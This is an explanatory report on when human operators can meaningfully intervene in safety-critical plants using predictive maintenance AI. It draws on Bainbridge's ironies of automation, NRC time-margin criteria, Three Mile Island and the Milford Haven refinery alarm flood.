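# Human operators and predictive maintenance AI in safety-critical plants: when people can meaningfully intervene

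## How a plant is controlled and where predictive maintenance AI fits

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast when a machine will fail, so that a crew can repair it first. Power stations, refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms have done this with ordinary statistics for many years. Their owners now also buy models that learn from data, software that recommends actions to control room staff and, in a few plants, learned controllers that move the valves themselves. All of these plants still rely on people to step in when the machinery or the software goes wrong. How much a person can do depends a good deal on where the software sits among the plant's other protections, most of which are older than it and work without it.

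### One compressor and its protections

In this example, a compressor pushes gas into a vessel at 20 bar, roughly twenty times atmospheric pressure. (The example uses invented pressures but a real order of events.) Sensors on the machine measure the pressure and flow of the gas, the temperature of the bearings that carry the shaft, and the shaft's vibration. People and software can change what happens only through a variable-speed motor and a few valves.

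The basic control system is the set of automatic controllers that hold temperature, pressure, level and flow at their set values. Here it repeatedly compares the measured pressure with 20 bar and speeds up or slows down the motor to close the gap. It makes these adjustments without anyone's approval, and nobody looks at them when the plant is running well.

If the pressure reaches 22 bar anyway, an alarm sounds in the control room. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former British safety inspector, defines an alarm as a sound or light that requires a response from a person, and adds that a signal with no defined response should not be an alarm. The operator, who runs the plant from the control room, can respond by slowing the motor by hand, diverting some of the gas or starting a spare machine.

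At 24 bar the safety instrumented system activates. It automatically shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a limit. Engineers keep it separate from the basic control system so that one fault does not disable both. Under *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), such a shutdown should not reset itself without good justification, so a person normally has to decide to restart the compressor. At 26 bar the gas pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, which needs neither electricity nor software.

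Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the diagram of these layers from the international standard for safety instrumented systems. The diagram places the plant's emergency response outside all of these layers, and the surrounding community's response outside that. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a vendor's introduction, describes the shutdown system as there "just in case" the operators and the basic control system fail.

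Safety engineers have estimated how much the operator adds to all this, and their figures are modest. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant's owner may claim one in a hundred at best. HSE accepts a claimed failure rate no lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years, for an ordinary control system. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses one failure in a hundred demands for a relief valve, though published values range from one in ten to one in 100,000.

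If every failure of the control system drives the pressure up, and the safety instrumented system also fails once in a hundred demands, the pressure gets past every layer about once in 11 × 10 × 100 × 100 years, or a little over a million years. Without the operator, this would happen about once in 110,000 years, or ten times as often.

That multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently, and the operator's layer is the one most likely to break the assumption. If a single pressure sensor feeds both the controller and the alarm, a stuck sensor disables both, and the factor of ten disappears even though nobody made a mistake. HSE therefore wants an alarm that carries a safety claim to be independent of the process control system, to stay on view while it is active, and to have a simple written response in which the operator has trained. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented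 Safety Functions* uses the industry's term for these, "highly managed alarms". The former inspector at Human Factors 101 went further as a regulator, holding that safety from major hazards must not depend on a human response to an alarm.

The relief valve responds only to pressure. If the compressor's bearing is wearing out, the plant has to rely on a vibration alarm, a vibration shutdown and the repair crew. Predictive maintenance is meant to detect this kind of wear well before the alarm goes off.

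### What each kind of AI may change

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, groups uses of AI by their level in the plant, from field sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. Small pre-trained models already run inside some local controllers. Models that spot early signs of trouble and alert operators are one level up, with the control-room systems. Predictive maintenance is above that, at the level of the whole site, where a database called a historian stores years of sensor readings.

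For the question of human intervention, it matters more what the software may change.

| Kind of AI | What it may change | Who sees its output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | Nothing in the plant; it reads stored data and produces a forecast | Usually maintenance engineers and planners |
| Advisory system | Nothing directly; a person carries out the recommended action or declines to | The operator |
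| Learned controller in closed loop | Valve positions, motor speeds or set values, within whatever limits engineers fix | Perhaps nobody, action by action; the operator sees the effects |

A forecasting model for the compressor might learn from the historian what motor speed, power and vibration normally go with a given flow of gas. It would then compare each day's readings with those predicted for a healthy machine. A gap that keeps growing suggests a fault, and the model would extrapolate the growth to estimate when the machine will stop doing its job. The forecast is useful only if it arrives early in the P-F interval, the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and functional failure. Since the model can only read data, its worst direct effect is a bad forecast, but that forecast can still lead people to make a bad repair or skip a necessary one.

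An advisory system recommends an action, such as slowing the compressor by 5 percent and bringing up the spare, and leaves a person to carry it out. The form of the advice varies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission company. GridOptions lays out evidence for and against several options instead of giving one recommendation to accept or reject, a form its designers chose to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. The paper also describes a proposal for grid assistants that would alert the operator ahead of time when the software's confidence in its own action is low. Both ideas come from power grids, where an operator often has many possible remedies, whereas a compressor with two valves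 and a spare offers fewer.

In closed-loop control, software acts on the plant without a person approving each action. The basic control system has always worked this way. A learned controller differs in that its rule for acting is derived from data, and the operator and the engineer who installed it may be unable to tell what that rule is. CISA advises caution with such "active" systems because a problem can escalate before the operator becomes aware of it. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control where no human is in the loop, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

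### Who decides, and who hears about the bearing

An operator makes decisions over seconds to hours, such as how hard to drive the compressor, whether to divert gas and whether to press the stop button. A maintenance engineer works over days and months, and decides whether a vibration trend is real, whether to send someone to inspect, what parts to order and how long the repair can wait. The shift manager works between the two and typically decides whether the plant can spare the machine that night, whom to call in and, in many plants, whether a costly shutdown goes ahead. Job titles and responsibilities differ between sites.

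A maintenance forecast tends to go to the engineer because the data is stored in the site-wide historian and the people who can act on "this bearing has about thirty days left" are those who order bearings. A thirty-day forecast also does not belong among the operator's alarms, because every alarm needs a defined response and the forecast requires no immediate action from the operator. HSE's guidance suggests logging such engineering events instead of alarming them, but adds that the plant may then need a system for judging the significance of what it has logged, so that maintenance staff act in time.

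Under this arrangement, an operator may push the compressor hard on a Saturday night to make up lost production while a forecast of bearing failure sits unread in an engineer's inbox. CISA recommends putting the monitoring of such a model into the operators' existing displays where possible. This would help, but it would also add one more thing to the screen.

CISA also describes a fictional case in which a model predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The case includes operations staff who schedule the work, maintenance staff who do it and equipment owners who pay for it. The only risk listed is that the owner might replace equipment too early, though a failure that the model misses would surely be worse. Elsewhere, the guidance warns that people who rely too much on AI can miss what the AI misses. This is one half of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency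 to follow automated advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, without checking other evidence.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people who remain. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft.

She starts from the designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. Designers' own errors are also a major source of operating trouble. More importantly, the designer automates what he can and leaves the operator the rest, whether or not people are good at it. In practice, the remaining tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

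Taking over requires skill with the controls, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, in few actions, while novices made it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did for normal operation.

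It also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is general knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people build by acting and seeing the result; classroom teaching does not replace this experience. The second is a current sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone whom an alarm has just called to the compressor has not had that time and must act on very little information.

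Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody must notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time if the owner installed it because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the judgement that the computer was there to replace. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

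Bainbridge also remarked that automatic control can camouflage a developing fault. Suppose dirt builds up inside the compressor so that it moves less gas per turn. The controller raises the speed to hold the pressure at 20 bar, so the reading the operator watches most doesn't change until the motor reaches its maximum speed. Bainbridge concluded that the automatic system should itself check for unusual movement in the variables. Forty years later, a forecasting model that monitors speed and power does roughly that.

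The paper is five pages long and reports no new experiments. Its argument draws on laboratory work about attention and skill, and on reasoning about control rooms that most readers will find hard to fault. Some of it is conjecture, and she marks it as such. For example, she expresses only "some concern" that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would lack. She also grants that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training. Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is unrealistic, though she adds that simulators can't rehearse faults nobody has thought of.

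The argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of AI than to others, because much of it depends on how much time people have to respond. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says that nobody should build the process. Manual shutdown is usable where the plant can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. People without time pressure, she writes, can be impressive problem solvers. A maintenance engineer with a thirty-day forecast has that freedom, but an operator who supervises a learned controller usually does not. An operator with an advisory system is somewhere in the middle, and Bainbridge warns that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who worked out the action themselves, and get no practice in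 working things out.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her irony to her own profession. It argues that human factors specialists treat variation in how people work as a liability to control through training, procedures, design and automation, even though few of those measures would work without that variation. If that is right, the factor of ten is an incomplete measure of the operator, because it counts failures to respond to an alarm but leaves out the small improvisations that kept the alarm from sounding.

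### Surprise, approval and the power to stop

Skill and knowledge are not enough if the operator misunderstands what the automation is doing. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) covers this problem in a handbook of human factors. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) restates the definition for aircraft, where an automation surprise occurs when the crew is surprised by something the automatic flight system does or fails to do. Similarly, an automation surprise occurs in a plant when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain.

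The surprise comes from an earlier mismatch between what the crew thought the system would do and what it was set to do. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered the mismatch when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then there might not be enough time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, when its users had an incomplete idea of how it worked, and when it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Their evidence is from cockpits, though they saw the same patterns in critical care medicine. A learned controller on a compressor could easily meet all three conditions. For example, it might open a valve in anticipation of a change in flow, and the operator would see only that the flow had dropped.

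Keeping a human in the loop can mean two quite different jobs. In the first, the operator must approve each action before it happens. A slow or absent operator causes delay, and the typical failure is approving everything. In the second, the software acts unless a supervisor stops it, so the action goes ahead if the supervisor is slow or absent. The supervisor must notice problems without being prompted by a request for approval, and quickly enough to keep up with the plant. CISA's guidance uses "human-in-the-loop" both for reviewing an AI system's recommendations before anyone acts on them and for adding points of intervention to a system already in control. Using one term for both is unfortunate because the difficulties with monitoring that Bainbridge describes apply mainly to the second job.

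An override on the compressor is useful only if the basic control system, or the operator working by hand, can hold the pressure afterwards. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, calls for an automated system to keep the user informed of its mode and intent, report its own failures and allow manual override. One remark Woods and Sarter heard from training managers was that the most important thing to learn is when to click the automation off.

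### Five conditions for a meaningful intervention

Together, these strands give a working definition of a meaningful intervention, which is an action by a person that can still change the outcome, taken for a reason the person understands. It needs five things, all of which must be present.

1. A warning. The model forecasts that the bearing will fail, but the forecast goes into a weekly summary. The bearing fails on Saturday and the engineer opens the summary on Monday.
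2. A correct picture. The pressure sensor has stuck at 20 bar. The operator hears a strange noise from the compressor, checks the pressure, finds it normal and concludes that the vessel is safe.
3. Enough time. A vibration alarm sounds twenty seconds before the shaft breaks, and finding out which machine is shaking takes a minute. The comparison of these two quantities gives the time margin.
4. A workable action. The operator knows that the gas should go through the spare compressor. The spare is in pieces in the workshop.
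5. Authority and skill. The operator is sure that the compressor should stop, but only the shift manager may order a stop that halts production, and the shift manager is not answering. Or the operator has the authority and has not run the machine by hand in six years.

In a real plant, different people may meet different conditions for intervening. The maintenance engineer has the warning, the operator has the controls and the shift manager has the authority, so none of them can intervene alone. Whether they can act together before the bearing fails depends on telephones, shift handovers and who is available, which the forecasting model's specification does not cover.

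## Three Mile Island and the nuclear test for relying on an operator

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania, the alarms, the controls and the people with authority to use them were all in one room. On 28 March 1979, the operators of the station's second reactor had more than an hour to stop a leak and save the fuel by closing one valve. They did not know about the leak, so they left the valve open, and part of the fuel melted. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, this was the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

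The NRC later wrote a test for deciding when a plant may rely on a person to act in an emergency. It wrote the test for fires, but the test also fits Three Mile Island well, and much of it concerns factors other than speed.

### The first two hours

The reactor was a pressurised-water design, in which pumps drive water past the hot fuel at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. This water then heats a separate supply of water in steam generators, producing the steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure in the first circuit. The relief valve at the top of the tank does the same job as the one on the compressor's vessel but needs electricity to open. If it leaks, operators can close a second valve on the same pipe, called the block valve.

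President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its report, *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, puts the start at 36 seconds after 4 a.m., when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped with the reactor at 97 percent power. The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later and the reactor soon after, but the fuel went on producing heat from radioactive decay. With less heat leaving the first circuit, its pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen back to 2,205 pounds per square inch (about 152 bar), but it stuck open.

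The control panel had a light for this valve. Engineers had added it after the valve stuck open during the plant's start-up tests, but they had connected it to the electrical command, so it was lit only when the device that opened the valve had power. That morning the device lost power, the light went out and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. No instrument on the panel showed the valve's real position, and nobody had taught the operators that the light was ambiguous.

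The operators also misjudged how much water was left. The vessel around the fuel had no water-level gauge, because in normal operation it was always full. They relied on the level in the pressuriser, and assumed that if the pressuriser had enough water, so did the vessel. That assumption fails when there is a leak at the top of the pressuriser. Steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and took up room, so the pressuriser stayed full while the total amount of water fell.

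Emergency pumps were meanwhile pushing cooling water into the circuit. The operators cut back the flow because the water threatened to fill the pressuriser, which would have removed the steam cushion normally used to control pressure. The falling pressure then made the main coolant pumps vibrate, so the operators turned those off too, the last of them about 100 minutes into the accident. These actions would have been sensible if the relief valve had closed, but with the valve still open, they uncovered the fuel.

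In those 100 minutes the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water, more than a third of what it held. The relief valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed the block valve at about 6:22 a.m. By then, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*, the fuel was severely damaged.

The operators had enough time to act. They could have closed the block valve from the control room at any point in the first hour, and the plant's owner would have faced little more than an unplanned shutdown. They could also have left the emergency pumps running, which required no diagnosis. The plant's automatic protection had responded correctly, and the operators overrode it. They intervened several times, promptly and for reasons they understood, but those reasons were false. Describing the accident as a failure to intervene is therefore a little too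 simple.

The operators also had evidence that something was wrong. The pressure kept falling while the pressuriser stayed full, and the main pumps were shaking. Neither fits well with a closed valve and a full circuit. But alarms were sounding throughout the room, a problem of which the Milford Haven refinery explosion is a clearer example, and the light and the pressuriser level agreed with each other. The displays at Three Mile Island all worked, whereas operators at the Callide power station lost all of theirs decades later. A blank panel might have made the Three Mile Island operators more suspicious.

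### People in place of a wall

NRC's test grew out of another accident, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant that damaged the cables of both the main and the backup equipment for shutting a reactor down safely. Under rules that NRC issued in 1980, an owner with both sets of cables in one area had three choices: a barrier that could resist fire for three hours, a clear gap of 20 feet with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar suppression system, or a one-hour barrier with the same detection and suppression.

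In the early 1990s it emerged that Thermo-Lag, a material many plants had used for these barriers, would not last for the required time. Some owners relied on operators to go out into the plant during a fire and work valves and breakers by hand, instead of replacing the material or moving the cables. The NRC told the industry in 2002 that doing this without approval broke the rules, and an industry representative replied that the practice was widespread.

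NRC therefore had to decide when an operator's action is an acceptable substitute for a fire barrier. NRC set out its criteria in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which engineers usually call NUREG-1852. The report covers only actions taken outside the control room in response to fire, and it is non-binding guidance for NRC's own reviewers.

The title makes the main distinction, between feasibility and reliability. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and the NRC accepts one success in three attempts as proof of that. An action is reliable if different crews can complete it repeatedly, with a high success rate, in somewhat varying conditions. A plant has to show both, and showing reliability takes most of the work.

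The NRC's criteria overlap considerably with the five conditions for a meaningful intervention but are more practical. Operators need instruments that show when the action is needed, guide them through it and confirm that it worked. The instruments must be redundant or varied enough to expose a false reading. The NRC warns particularly about single faults that corrupt several displays. For example, a computer uses the pressure signal to calculate how far the water is from boiling, so a bad signal makes both figures wrong, and an operator who compares them will find nothing amiss.

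The equipment must be within reach and undamaged, and any keys, ladders or special tools must be in a fixed place that everyone knows. Radios must work in a noisy room and, if the job requires breathing apparatus, through a mask. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the plant should generally not count on the action. Operators must have a written procedure and have trained in it, so that they don't have to look up a rarely used document during a fire. The person who does the job must have no other duties during the fire, which rules out members of the fire brigade and control room staff.

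The owner must then demonstrate the action in a timed trial with a crew chosen at random. As far as possible, the control room part takes place in the plant's training simulator, where the crew must recognise the problem from the readings a real fire would produce. To prevent the owner from making the trial easier, NRC does not allow it to choose only from the most recently trained crews, gather the tools beforehand or loosen a handwheel that is normally stiff. If people might have to come from the far side of the plant, the timing must include the walk.

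If the crew fails the demonstration, the owner can add people, move the tools closer or change the route, and try again. Otherwise the owner has to build the barrier.

### How analysts count the minutes

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people fail at a task. Its practitioners lay out an emergency on a timeline that starts with the failure. The system time window runs from there to the point after which action no longer helps. People cannot respond until they receive a cue, such as an alarm, so the analyst subtracts the delay before it arrives:

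time available = system time window − delay to the cue

time required = diagnosis time + execution time

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required

Diagnosis time covers examining the evidence and deciding to act. Under the NRC's definition, execution time includes fetching equipment and procedures, travelling to the location, doing the work and checking that it had the intended effect.

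Process plants use a related quantity, the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if nothing is done. It is usually somewhat longer than the system time window, because a remedy takes time to work. Suppose a vessel will burst ten minutes after its pressure controller fails, and an open vent needs two minutes to bring the pressure down. The process safety time is ten minutes, but the operator has only eight minutes to open the vent. The process safety time depends on volumes, flows and heat, so a designer can lengthen it, for instance with a larger tank, but training cannot.

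An invented example shows how a forecast changes these numbers. A cooling pump fails, and the machine it cools will be damaged unless the spare pump is running within 60 minutes. An alarm sounds at minute 10. The operators need 12 minutes to find out what has happened and decide what to do, and 18 minutes to reach the spare, start it and confirm that water is flowing. They have 50 minutes and need 30, a margin of 67 percent.

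The plant's owner now installs software that detects the failing pump at minute 2 from its pattern of flow and power. If the operators act at once, the margin rises to 93 percent. But if they have seen the software raise false alarms, they may check the pump's other readings first. If that takes 10 minutes, the margin falls to 45 percent, lower than it was without the software.

| | Alarm only | Forecast, acted on at once | Forecast, checked first |
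|---|---|---|---|
| Cue arrives at | minute 10 | minute 2 | minute 2 |
| Time available | 50 minutes | 58 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Time required | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time margin | 67% | 93% | 45% |

The software gave the operators eight more minutes, but if they spend more than about five of them on checking, the percentage margin is worse than it was without the software. The margin falls quickly because checking uses up spare minutes and also lengthens the job, and the analyst measures the spare minutes as a percentage of the job's length. This measure is reasonable because a longer job usually has more that can go wrong.

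Operators will surely want to check a forecast before acting on it, since they may do the same with an actual fire. The NRC separates preventive actions, which a crew takes as soon as it has located a fire, from reactive ones, which wait until the crew has diagnosed equipment damage. In principle, a preventive action needs no further diagnosis, but experts the NRC consulted said that a crew may still delay to make sure the fire is serious enough.

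The penalty almost disappears if the forecast comes early enough. A warning that arrives before the failure makes the delay in the formula negative. If a bearing has thirty days left, ten minutes of checking hardly matters. The forecast in the example causes trouble because it arrives only eight minutes before the alarm would have sounded anyway.

### Which actions to leave to people

Designers of nuclear plants have to decide whether the plant can wait for an operator or needs an automatic system before there is a crew whose response they can time. The standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 deals with this choice. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) separates actions that an operator may perform from those that need automatic protection or a redesign. The society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*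 (1994) covers accidents in which the reactor has already shut itself down, and sets minimum intervals that the design must allow before the safety analysis can rely on an operator's action.

The society deliberately made these intervals long enough that a competent crew should normally act sooner. It did not intend them as target times for procedures or training. If the plant would be harmed before the interval ends, the designer cannot argue that a good operator would have acted faster.

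The 2019 edition, retitled *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, shifts the emphasis to methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time limits on manual actions. Tracking is a sensible addition because an action that took 18 minutes when the plant opened may take longer after someone has moved a ladder or fitted a locked door.

The society describes the 1994 intervals as within a range of "empirically valid response times". NRC's team considered using them for fires, but found the data limited, too broad to generalise well, probably too cautious for most of the actions in question, and without a clear enough technical basis. It also searched databases for measured response times and found none that it could apply directly to work outside the control room. This is weak evidence on which to base a whole field of safety analysis,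 and it explains why NRC relies so heavily on timing a real crew in its own plant.

### How much margin is enough

The NRC agrees that the people who supply the numbers for such calculations are optimistic. It cites Swain and Guttmann's standard handbook of human reliability, according to which time estimates based on judgement are often too low and an error by a factor of two is unsurprising. In extreme cases, the NRC had seen errors by a factor of three. In one example, a complex job such as lining up and starting an entire emergency injection system was estimated to take 30 minutes but took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration.

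A demonstration replaces a guess about how long an action takes with a measurement, but one made under favorable conditions. Nobody fills a room with smoke or floods a corridor for an exercise, and the crew is not frightened. On a running reactor, the crew may have to mime turning a valve that it cannot safely turn. The NRC's remedy was to add extra time to the demonstrated time, and in April and May 2004 it gathered six experts to work out how much. Five were NRC staff, including a former reactor operator, and the sixth was an independent specialist in fire risk.

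The first case was a fire that could force open the relief valves on a pressuriser, the same kind of valve that had stuck at Three Mile Island. In the first version, an operator goes to a cabinet as soon as the crew has located the fire and pulls the fuses so that the valves cannot open. This took nine minutes in a demonstration, and 20 were available. The experts' first estimates of how much time a real fire might add ranged from one minute to 30. After they explained their reasons to each other, their new estimates were all between nine and 18 minutes. For most of them, that came to about double the demonstrated time.

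In the second version, the valves have already opened and the crew must notice that they are open. The demonstrated time was 4.5 minutes, with 1.5 minutes to diagnose the open valves and call someone, and 3 minutes to reach the cabinet, pull the fuses and confirm the result. The experts added between 7.5 and 25 minutes. These figures are rough because the experts rushed the estimates at the end of the second day, and some included delays in finding the fire that others left out. Still, the figures suggest that an action needs proportionally more extra time when it begins with a diagnosis.

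In two longer cases, the crew rearranged a cooling system. The experts' totals for the first averaged about one and a half times the demonstrated 24 minutes. For the second, which took 32 minutes in the demonstration, their totals ranged from 43 to 60 minutes. The panel recommended that the time available be at least twice the demonstrated time, a margin of 100 percent, partly so that a crew could make a mistake and correct it. The hypothetical cooling pump fails this standard in every column of the table, although it comes close when the operators act on the forecast at once, with 58 minutes available and 60 required.

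The factor of two is a considered opinion, not a measurement. The experts' second answers agreed more closely than their first because they had talked to each other, and the NRC itself warns that such panels can lose minority views or defer to a dominant member. The first answers ranged from one minute to 30, and that range is probably a better guide to how much anyone knew.

The factor never became a rule. NRC dropped the regulation it had wanted the figure for and kept the exercise as an appendix, noting that nobody has to use it. Industry groups had objected to any single margin. The owners of boiling-water reactors argued that the fire analysis already assumed the worst at every step, so much so that the assumptions themselves created the need for a manual action, and that NRC was now adding more caution. NRC replied that the uncertainties were real, but it agreed to change the form of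 the margin. An owner who calculates the time available very cautiously, and runs a demonstration close to real fire conditions, may need little or no extra time. The less the calculation and the demonstration cover, the more time the owner must add.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about a fixed number. It also shifts the argument to whether the demonstration was realistic, and the owner knows far more about that than the reviewer does.

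### Three Mile Island under these criteria

The NRC published its criteria 28 years after the accident and for a different purpose, so they apply only loosely to the block valve, but the result is still fairly clear.

| Criterion | Closing the block valve on 28 March 1979 |
|---|---|
| Time | Met: about 100 minutes before the last main pump stopped, for one action in the control room |
| Working, accessible equipment | Met: the block valve stopped the leak when the operators finally closed it |
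| Tolerable surroundings | Met: the operators were in their own control room |
| Instruments | Failed: the light showed the command, the vessel had no level gauge and the pressuriser level was misleading |
| Training | Failed: nobody had taught the operators that the light could be wrong |
| Demonstration | Doubtful: it would have helped only if the exercise had reproduced the misleading light |

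The American Nuclear Society reaches much the same conclusion and names inadequate instruments and inadequate emergency training as root causes. The doubtful entry matters because a demonstration is supposed to catch what the other criteria miss. Suppose that before the accident the plant had timed a crew responding to a stuck relief valve, with the simulator set to show the valve as open. The crew would have closed the block valve within minutes, and the owner would have recorded a large margin. The test would have exposed the flaw only if the instructor had left the light off while the valve was open, and an instructor who thought of that would probably have had the light rewired.

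The timeline has a similar weakness. The NRC counts the time available from when a cue is presented, and it is hard to say when that was. An analyst could start the clock 13 seconds into the accident, when the valve failed to close, and find about 100 minutes available. But the operators' cue at that moment was a light going out, which they took to mean that no action was needed. If the clock starts only when operators get a warning they can use, it may not have started until the fuel was already in danger.

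A larger time margin does not solve this problem. The experts in 2004 allowed a minute and a half to diagnose an open relief valve. Even the most pessimistic, who added 25 minutes, estimated about half an hour in total, while the crew at Three Mile Island took 142 minutes. The experts had assumed that smoke, stress and stiff equipment would slow the crew, but that its instruments would be basically right. A crew that is confident in a wrong diagnosis has stopped looking for the right one, and doubling its time gives it longer to act on the mistake.

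So the protection against a wrong picture has to come from the instruments, and NRC's demand for varied evidence matters more here than its arithmetic. The same demand applies to predictive software. If a model had learned the state of the relief valve from the signal that fed the light, it would also have reported a closed valve, and the operators would have had three indications in agreement instead of two. A model that compared the falling pressure with the full pressuriser might have helped, if its training data had included that combination or it could at least flag the combination as unusual.

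After the accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for instruments, training, staffing and automatic shutdown. In fire guidance from the early 1980s, which NUREG-1852 quotes, the NRC told owners to provide a way to detect equipment that has operated when it should not have, and a procedure for dealing with it. The guidance's first example is closing the block valve when a relief valve opens by itself.

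## The Milford Haven refinery explosion: too many alarms to act on

On 24 July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in west Wales, were trying to steady a disturbed plant while relying on a control system that showed a shut valve as open. A wrong valve indication had also misled the crew at Three Mile Island fifteen years earlier. The Milford Haven operators had much longer to find the fault, about five hours, and hundreds of alarms to work from, but by the end the alarms were arriving faster than anyone could read them.

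### From a lightning strike to a broken pipe

A thunderstorm that Sunday morning upset several of the refinery's units, and lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil. The refinery shut that unit down, which disturbed the units that depended on it. The catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products, kept running.

One of the cracker's columns separated butane and similar gases from petrol. When liquid began flowing into this column again, the outlet valve at the bottom stayed shut. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the regulator's investigation, lists the shut valve and the false indication that it was open among the causes, along with poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments.

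The column filled up, its pressure rose and its relief valves opened. They discharged into the flare system, which burns off whatever a refinery cannot contain. A drum ahead of the flare was meant to catch liquid so that only gas would reach the flame. The plant's owner had earlier changed the pumping system so that it emptied this drum more slowly, without assessing the possible consequences. The drum overfilled, liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and drifted until they ignited at 1:23 p.m. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

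The operators could have prevented the explosion by shutting down the cracker at almost any time that morning, without knowing anything about the valve. HSE concluded that they tried to keep the unit running when they should have stopped it. They probably expected the disturbance to pass, as most do. HSE also found that the control room displays gave no proper overview of the process. A display comparing the liquid entering the column with the liquid leaving it would have shown that something was badly wrong, and the investigators recommended such displays.

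### Two seconds per alarm

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes the staff as facing "a barrage of alarms for five hours". The investigators counted 2,040 alarms in the control system, 87 percent of them high priority, so the operators could learn almost nothing from an alarm's priority. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms.

Alarms arrived on average every 2.3 seconds, or every 4.7 seconds for each operator if they divided the work evenly. In a demonstration used by the NRC's fire experts, a crew took a minute and a half to diagnose an open relief valve and call someone to deal with it. At Milford Haven, another 39 alarms would have reached the control room in that time.

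The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group of companies working with Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, assumes that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process begin to recover. At that rate, two operators would need about 23 hours to handle 275 alarms.

This calculation overstates the work, because some of the 275 alarms shared a cause. One shut valve can set off alarms for a high level, a high pressure, an open relief valve and a filling drum, and a single correct action would deal with them all. But an operator has to understand the fault before grouping the alarms this way, and at Milford Haven the operators were trying to understand the fault from the alarms. They also had to pick out the drum's high-level alarm, the one most directly linked to the accident, from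 all the others.

The refinery's problem was not unusual. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. IChemE Safety Centre observes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. Operators flooded with alarms tend to notice that something is wrong, then stop using the alarm list and look for the cause in other ways. This is a sensible way to cope, but it leaves the plant without the protection its alarms were supposed to provide.

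### What the standards ask for

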